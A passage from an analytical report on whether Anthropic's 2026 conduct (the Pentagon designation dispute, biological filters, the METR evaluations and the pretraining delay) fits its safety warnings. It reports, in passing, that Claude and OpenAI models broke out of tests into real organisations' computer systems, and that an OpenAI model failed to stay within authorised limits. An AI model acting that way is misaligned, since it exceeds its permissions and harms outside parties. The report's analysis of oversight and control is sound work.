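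In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

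The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. At the end of February its revenue was running at $19 billion a year, so the $200 million contract was worth less than four days' sales. The designation was much more dangerous, because it let the government stop its contractors from using Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, and Anthropic depends on them for computing power, so a broad ban might have damaged its relationships with them.

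Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused. That day, Mowshowitz's *AI #157* described the Pentagon as about to take one of two extreme steps against the company.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law about adversaries who compromise national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers interference by "any person" |
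| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The law didn't allow the designation, which was also illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | The law doesn't require hostile intent, and the Pentagon's worry was reasonable |
| Result | A permanent ban on enforcing this designation | This designation stays in force |

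The appeals court didn't find that Anthropic had meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

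The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On either court's account, Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by accepting the term.

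Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by 13 November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, and that the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its contracts. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But a cautious contractor may drop Claude sooner, and Anthropic would lose that customer without any recorded ban.

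### Was the Pentagon dispute about catastrophe?

The dispute was mostly about principles other than safety. Surveillance of Americans threatens privacy and democracy, and could be terrible without meeting the scaling policy's definition of a catastrophe. It fits better with Amodei's separate fear that governments will use AI to abuse their own people.

Autonomous weapons are a mixed case. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, praised Amodei for resisting the use of unreliable AI on military targets without a human in the loop. This is a safety concern, since mistakes by such weapons could kill many people. But the objection applies even to a fairly weak model that makes errors, and doesn't depend on the kind of loss of control that Anthropic's founders warned about.

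Marcus also showed how much military work the two prohibitions allowed. He cited a Washington Post report that Maven, a targeting system that runs on Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets as the Pentagon planned strikes on Iran. A person still had to approve each one. If the system produces 80 targets an hour, as Marcus says the press reported, that person has 45 seconds for each and will probably trust the system. Anthropic refused to remove the human from the decision, but its rule doesn't guarantee enough time to review each target.

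Some people who dislike both uses may still partly agree with the government. Elected officials and courts decide what is lawful in a war, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from them. Anthropic can answer that no company has to sell a product for every purpose and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. That is a better defense of the refusal than of staying in the Pentagon's systems, where Claude might refuse a request at a bad moment.

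The refusal is the best evidence about Anthropic's character on Amodei's list. The company faced a specific demand, a deadline and a public threat, and a purely commercial company would have been strongly tempted to sign. Anthropic kept to its position after the government carried out the threat and after losing in court.

Anthropic may also have gained from the dispute. Many of its staff joined for its mission and would be expensive to replace. Its revenue rate rose by 58% in the six weeks or so after the refusal, though probably more because of its models than because of the Pentagon. Anthropic couldn't have counted on that growth in February. Its prospectus still warned in October of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's actions, Reuters reported.

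### What do the biological safeguards cost?

Amodei's list also includes the filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic has used them since it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, and in Fable 5 they are broad enough that Mowshowitz called them "crazy aggressive". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons.

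Filters like these block far more honest users than dangerous ones, even when they work well. Suppose biologists and others send a million requests, and ten come from people trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten and stops 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 honest requests, or roughly 1,100 for every dangerous one. A stricter filter might catch the tenth, but it would probably block thousands more honest requests.

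Those numbers are invented, and the real ones don't seem to be public. Anthropic would know how often its filters fire and could estimate from a sample how often they are wrong. It would have more trouble counting the customers who left as a result, since a laboratory that gives up on Claude may never explain why. The anonymous biologist's complaint shows that the filters annoy at least some people in the field, but not how many sales Anthropic has lost.

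Anthropic probably loses little business from each blocked request. Fable 5 passes risky questions to Opus 4.8, which means many users get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Biologists are also a small share of Anthropic's customers, far more of whom write software. But drug companies spend heavily on research, and a rival with looser filters could win their business.

A commercial rival would have filters too, so the sacrifice is only the difference between Anthropic's filters and the weaker ones such a rival would choose. Fear of catastrophe explains that difference better than profit does. Anthropic could help outsiders judge the size of the difference by publishing the rate of wrongly blocked requests, which wouldn't reveal how the filters work.

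### Did Anthropic pay for supporting SB 53?

SB 53 is a California law that requires the largest AI developers to disclose how they handle severe risks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in it when supporting regulation was "politically perilous", and that the company had wanted a stronger version.

Complying with SB 53 does not seem very burdensome. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* called a later Illinois law "not a particularly burdensome bill", though it has the same transparency rules and adds outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed that law. Any sacrifice Anthropic made by supporting SB 53 was therefore mainly political, and the administration's later hostility suggests that this risk was real.

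Critics say that Anthropic then tried to weaken such laws. Its draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill already before Congress, and found that Anthropic's draft limited the states more but had weaker enforcement. He concluded that the company's policy staff had put its business interests first. Charlie Bullock, whom he quoted, called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information, but agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways.

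The biggest disagreement was over who could block a dangerous model. Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to need a court's approval. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended this requirement as a protection against abuse and promised to rewrite the draft bill's section on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that the government needs to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

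Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, since the same administration had declared it a security risk and switched off its best model. But the court requirement would also protect its sales. A company worried mainly about catastrophe might accept some risk of unfair treatment so that the government could act quickly. The draft suggests that by September Anthropic was less willing to accept that risk.

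### The rest of Amodei's list

Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China and supports American export controls on chips. Refusing those sales loses it customers in a very large market. The export controls also hold back its Chinese competitors, so its support for them is poor evidence of sacrifice, although Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI was dropping its support. Both policies follow from Amodei's belief that democracies should lead in AI, so they are easier to reconcile with his warnings than the sale of shares to Abu Dhabi is.

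The largest item by dollar value may be a recent gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, the gift was worth about $88 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. Shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, so the gift doesn't take cash out of the business or slow its research. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, so the gift doesn't reduce the founders' control either. The gift is generous, but it makes AI safer only if the fund spends the money on safety.

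Amodei also counted Anthropic's long reports on its models and his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The reports take staff time and give critics material, and the essay may have annoyed the White House. The table leaves out the essay, because any harm it did to Anthropic is too uncertain to assess, and adds the Fable 5 suspension for comparison.

| Item | Cost to Anthropic | Other explanation | What outsiders can check |
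|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos | Up to four months of public sales, perhaps worth hundreds of millions of dollars or very little | Too few chips; publicity; fear of harming large customers | Release dates and who got access, but not spare capacity |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to about $200 million, federal customers and some contractors | Loyalty of staff and a better reputation | Most of it, through court records |
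| Biological safeguards | Blocked requests and possibly lost customers; no public figures | Fear of lawsuits and disgrace | Whether the filters work, but not how many honest users they stop |
| Supporting SB 53 | Political hostility; little cost of compliance | Influence over rules that were coming anyway | Public support, but not private lobbying |
| No sales to Chinese companies | Customers in a large market | Good relations with Washington; fear of copying | The policy, but not the lost sales |
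| Supporting export controls | Some political goodwill | Weaker Chinese competitors | Public statements |
| Stock for the public benefit fund | Perhaps $88 billion, borne by shareholders | Goodwill before the listing | The size of the gift, and later how the fund spends it |
| Long safety reports | Staff time and criticism | Legal duties; trust among business customers | The reports, but not what Anthropic leaves out |
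| Fable 5 suspension | About 18 days of sales of its best public model | Anthropic didn't choose it | The government's order and the dates |

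## Has Anthropic slowed down since it called for a slower pace?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks and put the general release of new frontier models on hold. Until then the company had released models about as often as before, and its models had been improving about twice as fast as they did up to late 2025. The postponement is probably real, but the public can't check how long it is.

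### The pauses of July and August

During security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks some of its riskier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The training has presumably resumed, but it is less clear whether the evaluations have.

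*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff in the months before the article, mainly from the teams that build and run its models. They now work on security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), with no set end date.

Most companies would have done something similar, because a model that breaks into strangers' computers exposes its owner to lawsuits. OpenAI also paused some training that summer after its agents attacked another company. The pauses didn't stop Anthropic from building new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October.

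### What Amodei proposed in September

In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). He later summarised his plan in three steps.

1. AI companies take in embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access close to an employee's.
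2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and that step doesn't slow anything down. The other two depend on governments and rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it. Amodei hadn't promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, so he didn't break a promise when it kept up its pace that autumn.

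### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic acted on the first step within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

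Staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

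METR is the only organisation with this much access. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he still preferred the arrangement to nothing. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, METR is there at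 Anthropic's invitation.

Krell is right that six people can't review everything. But they could answer some narrow questions well, such as whether Anthropic moved the start of a training run. METR is also reasonably independent. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The embedded team doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November, but they came from an earlier project. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators.

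### Twice as fast

For the earlier project, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index gives 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

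METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in computing power. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with much uncertainty. It also saw no clear evidence of obstacles that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The doubling doesn't show that Anthropic sped up after Amodei's essay. METR compared a whole year with the period before it, and only the last seven weeks of its visit came after 12 September. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, and the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain. But by METR's account, Anthropic was accelerating when Amodei asked for a slowdown, and at least one of the unreleased models probably finished training after the essay.

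The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster, and he also called the causes commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

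METR's second report concerned what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its public Risk Report that month, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

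The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because 2 is the figure in Anthropic's own policy. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated research if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and also twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the later report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

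By METR's central figures, Anthropic is close to the threshold but not clearly past it, because progress is not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. At the top of METR's range, the pace has risen to 3. If AI's share is still 80%, the pace without AI would be 1.4, and the multiple is about 2.1. This is rough arithmetic on uncertain numbers, and METR's staff have seen evidence that the public hasn't.

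Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to slow down. Since February, its policy has required a delay only if the company is clearly ahead of its rivals or if all of them are careful. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to the policy.

### Releases and research after the September essay

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic repeatedly issues warnings around the time of a product launch or financing event.

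The timing of the Opus 5.5 launch is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic released a main model every 44 days on average in 2026, so a warning published on a random day had a nearly one-in-four chance of being followed by a launch within ten days. Opus 5.5 must also have been nearly finished when the essay appeared.

The call for a slower pace made no visible difference to Anthropic's release schedule. Fable 5.2 came out 48 days after Opus 5.5, close to the year's average gap between releases. This is consistent with Amodei's request that companies improve models more slowly, since selling a finished model doesn't improve it. But each launch gives rivals a new model to beat, which makes the slowdown he wants less likely.

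Anthropic was also giving Claude more of the company's research work. The company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make those ratings. Claude also writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker.

Neither figure measures how much faster the company moves. In informal polls on Slack, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Suppose researchers spend half their time on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster and half waiting for experiments that AI doesn't shorten. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 50 days of waiting and about 4 days of work, so it finishes 1.8 times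 as fast. The even split is invented, but it shows how staff could honestly estimate a gain of 12 times when a measurement shows about two.

METR found that AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers and had not yet replaced them, but saw some signs that it would soon do more alone. Anthropic was therefore moving towards recursive self-improvement, although humans were still in charge of the research. Giving AI more of this research is the part of Anthropic's conduct that is hardest to reconcile with Amodei's warnings, because it is a large part of what he thinks the industry should slow down.

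### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described several steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The table lists the four that relate most directly to its pace.

| Step | What it restricts | What it leaves alone | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The next model's pretraining moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Sale of current models; further training of models that already exist | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
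| Hold on releases | General release of new frontier models | Sale of current models | When Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable | Safety, security and alignment research with the new model | 14 days after training, for each model |
| Staff moves | More than 100 further technical staff, including several senior leaders, leave the teams that build its models | The rest of those teams | No public end date |

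In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay would give Anthropic time to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". He said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan reported rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, but the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

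Scripps News reported that the company was also setting up new computing systems to protect the weights from theft. In February, Anthropic's policy stopped requiring the company to provide this kind of security unilaterally, so it is voluntarily doing some of what it had once promised.

The staff moves may slow Anthropic more than the later start does. The chips are available for pretraining again after six weeks, but a senior researcher who moves to safety work for a year doesn't help train any of the company's models in that time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly argued that the announcement was more than a delay because Anthropic was also moving many of its researchers. How much this slows Anthropic depends on how many people remain on the teams they leave. Some of the alignment and security work will also make Claude a better product.

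The hold on releases had done Anthropic little harm by the time it was announced. Fable 5.2 had come out only three weeks earlier, and at the year's average pace the next main model wasn't due until about 23 December. If the hold lasts into February, the gap between main models will be the longest in the year or so since Claude Opus 4.5 was released.

### The 14-day wait and the law Amodei wants

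The wait is meant to keep AI from improving its successors faster than people can study them. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called it experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit. Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait, 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend that wait.

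The required wait would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's, and the difference in effect could be even larger. Suppose a laboratory finishes a stronger model every 45 days, roughly how often the unreleased models in METR's report appeared. It finishes model A on 1 March, model B on 15 April and model C on 30 May.

| Wait | First day model A can help build stronger models | Newest model finished by then |
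|---|---|---|
| None | 1 March | A |
| 14 days | 15 March | A |
| 60 days | 30 April | B |
| 90 days | 30 May | C |

With a 14-day wait, researchers can still use each model for a month before the next one exists. With a 60-day wait, they are always at least one model behind, and with a 90-day wait at least two. The longer waits would weaken the loop between one generation and the next, while 14 days would only interrupt it briefly. Safety tests would probably take up part of the 14 days anyway. The law might not cover every new model, since Amodei's proposal concerns significantly more powerful ones.

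Amodei's reason for not adopting the longer wait alone is that rivals would use their newest models while Anthropic used old ones. Anthropic therefore chose a wait it thought it could keep without falling too far behind. But if safety requires 60 days, a 14-day wait leaves most of the danger in place.

It is also unclear who will check that Anthropic waits. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches pointed out that Amodei made the best case against relying on such a rule when he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". METR's embedded team could help if Anthropic let it inspect records of which jobs used a new model and report any breaches.

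The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for a federal law. The others are risk assessments that also cover models used inside companies, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a rule to pace the frontier. That last rule would let the government block the training or deployment of models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei now wants federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This position favors Anthropic's interests much less than the company's leaked draft bill, which limited the states. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the new position. However, Tech Trenches noted that the speed limit had no legislative text or sponsor yet.

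### Two accounts of one delay

Anthropic had disclosed the delay once before, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The table compares the two accounts, using Tech Trenches' quotations from the prospectus.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "for more than a month" | At least six weeks |
| Purpose | Better protection against theft of the weights | Better protection of the weights, and better alignment |
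| Context | A list of risks to investors, with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic compared with competitors | An argument for slowing the whole industry |

The accounts are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month and a company can have two purposes. But alignment appears only in the later account, at least in the passages Tech Trenches quotes. Security against theft is the better-supported purpose, because false statements are riskier in a prospectus than in an essay. A purely commercial company would also want such security, because anyone who stole the weights would have a product that cost billions of dollars to make.

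The earlier date also supports Anthropic because it means the criticism that followed can't have caused the delay. Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, before METR published its reports and before a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. The coalition's statement came only days before the listing, and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. These critics may have influenced how Anthropic presented the delay in November.

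### Could the delay be an ordinary gap?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Amodei gave a figure of two months but no dates, Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough, and the public cannot see when pretraining starts. Plans also slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or an unfinished dataset. A company could describe such a delay as caution, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

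A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would in any normal cycle. METR's dates are consistent with that, because one of the unreleased models finished training in September or October. Even if the delay is deliberate, Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or improve its existing models.

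Others in the discussion thought a fake pause unlikely. One expected somebody to blow the whistle, and another thought Anthropic wouldn't throw away people's trust for such a small gain. Hundreds of employees probably know roughly when the run was supposed to start, and several safety researchers who have left Anthropic are willing to criticise it. Together with the legal risk of a false prospectus, this makes it likely that Anthropic did delay something. It is weaker evidence about how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have lost anyway.

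Anthropic could largely settle the question by letting METR compare the original plan with the actual start date. METR could then confirm the length of the delay without publishing anything about the model's design.

### What has the delay cost?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and it is when compared with leads on Epoch AI's capability index, which have typically lasted about seven weeks. A six-week delay can use up nearly all of such a lead. The loss in capability is modest, though, because the best score on the index rises by less than two points in that time.

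Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed at $106.45, up 15.9%. Tech Trenches took the opening rise as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as a cost. But it also reported that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about the delay.

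A share price also reflects everything else investors expect from a company. The opening rise was worth roughly $115 billion, based on Anthropic's value at its first day's close. At October's rate, Anthropic's sales come to about $9 billion in six weeks. Even if the delay had cost it all of that, the loss would have been less than a tenth of the rise and easy to miss. Investors may also have liked the prospect of a law that slows Anthropic's rivals, or thought that a reputation for caution would bring in customers. The rise is good evidence that investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but it can't show whether Anthropic would have been worth more without the delay.

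Google's releases are a more direct indication of how slowing down could weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Google, the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Coding is Anthropic's most important market. In September, a Google manager also said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

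Google must have trained those models before November, so it didn't build them in response to Anthropic's wait. But they show how little time Anthropic can lose without falling behind. The hold on releases could lose Anthropic customers now, because it can't release a new model to compete with Neon. The later start to pretraining won't hurt its business until the next generation is ready to sell, probably well into 2027.

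Nothing appeared to change in the first days after the essay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic's current models remained available and that the start date was still January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and alignment aren't good enough by then. If Google or OpenAI takes a clear lead over the winter and Anthropic still waits longer, that decision will be much harder to explain by commercial motives than the first six weeks of delay.

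## Do the founders' beliefs explain the record, or would any company in its place have acted the same way?

People who agree on the facts of Anthropic's record still disagree about what drives the company. Some credit the founders' fear of AI, some blame competition or marketing, and others think the fear itself makes Anthropic race. OpenAI and Google are a rough comparison because they build similar models under similar pressure. Their conduct suggests that many developers would have paused some work after the security incidents of 2026, whatever their leaders believed. The claim that Anthropic's leaders invented their fear to sell a product has the least evidence.

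### Four explanations

Anthropic explains its conduct as guided by fear, as far as competition allows. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei wrote that there are "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". On the day Anthropic listed its shares, he compared AI development to driving. He said that a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour could now go 200, and that Anthropic would go perhaps 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, which would be 120 miles an hour in this comparison, with a range from 78 to 180. METR finished its visit in October, so it couldn't measure any effect of the later pretraining delay.

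Others think competitive pressure overrides safety concerns whenever the stakes are high. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, wrote in a resignation letter quoted by Gizmodo that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), expected investors to exert pressure whenever a safety decision hurt the share price. He also thought the founders and employees could ally against the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NPR reported that dissolving the trust requires a majority vote of shareholders and the approval of all seven founders, so any one founder could block it. A special class of stock gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If those votes count toward dissolving the trust, the founders might not need support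 from any outside shareholder.

A more cynical explanation is that safety is a brand or a way to get favourable rules. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti reported. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's benefit. Jensen Huang of Nvidia claimed that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that Amodei had ever claimed this, and pointed out that the transparency standard he wanted would bind Anthropic too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Nvidia also told Fortune (2025) that lobbying for regulatory capture was "not a 'race to the top'".

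Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm its models already do. In *Anthropic delenda est*, the campaigner Elmore objects that Anthropic's image makes it seem acceptable to build superintelligence at all. Her objection would hold even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere.

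The last explanation is that fear of AI can itself be a reason to race. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had done pretraining research there and at OpenAI. According to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), he wrote that staff at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that the company was trapped in a race to be first because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. An NDTV opinion column, *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, says that keeping up with rivals "can always be used to justify" speed. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who dismisses superintelligence as a fairy tale, argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on their winning care less about the damage they do in the process.

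| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear guides Anthropic within limits | Real losses for safety, larger when Anthropic is ahead or the danger grows | A clear lead that Anthropic uses only to get further ahead |
| Competition decides when the stakes are high | Rules that give way shortly before they bind; sacrifices that are small or easy to reverse | A refusal that survives a serious threat; a long wait while a rival takes the lead |
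| Safety is a brand or a regulatory strategy | Visible, cheap precautions; support for rules Anthropic already meets; less fear in private than in public | Precautions nobody hears about; warnings that lose customers; more fear in private than in public |
| Fear recommends racing | Heavy spending on both speed and safety; less hurry when rivals slow down | The same hurry whatever rivals do; contentment with second place |

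The brand explanation's predictions fit the evidence poorly. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Anthropic's warnings have also annoyed customers. After it partly supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024, the head of Y Combinator warned that "your API customers are actively paying attention", meaning the firms that build products on Claude. From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, a blog post by an opponent of the bill, quoted him with approval and listed Anthropic among suitable targets for a boycott.

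Some of the evidence, especially the leaked draft bill, supports the regulatory version of the charge. But a company can believe a danger is real and still prefer rules that suit its business.

Anthropic's own explanation has the opposite problem of being very hard to refute, because any sacrifice can be attributed to fear and the lack of one to limits set by competition. The explanation becomes testable only when Anthropic states those limits in advance. It did this in part in 2026, when it promised to delay a highly capable model if the company was clearly ahead of its competitors.

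If Anthropic races only because it distrusts its rivals, it should ease off when they slow down, whereas if it wants the market, it should speed up. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026. That autumn Anthropic released two main models but also postponed its next pretraining run, which gives some support to both explanations. Google was meanwhile releasing new models, so Anthropic had a reason to keep going under either one.

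### What OpenAI and Google did in 2026

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that they are afraid of AI. Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* reported in 2023 that Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No leader from Meta had signed it.

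Three years after the statement, the signatories' companies behaved differently. OpenAI paused training, and Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused some training in the summer and postponed pretraining in the autumn. Google kept releasing new Gemini models. Signing the statement is therefore a poor predictor of what a company will do.

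A pause doesn't tell us much about a leader's beliefs either, because these companies differed in several other ways.

- **Incidents.** OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. The press accounts of those announcements describe nothing similar at Google, so Google had less to repair.
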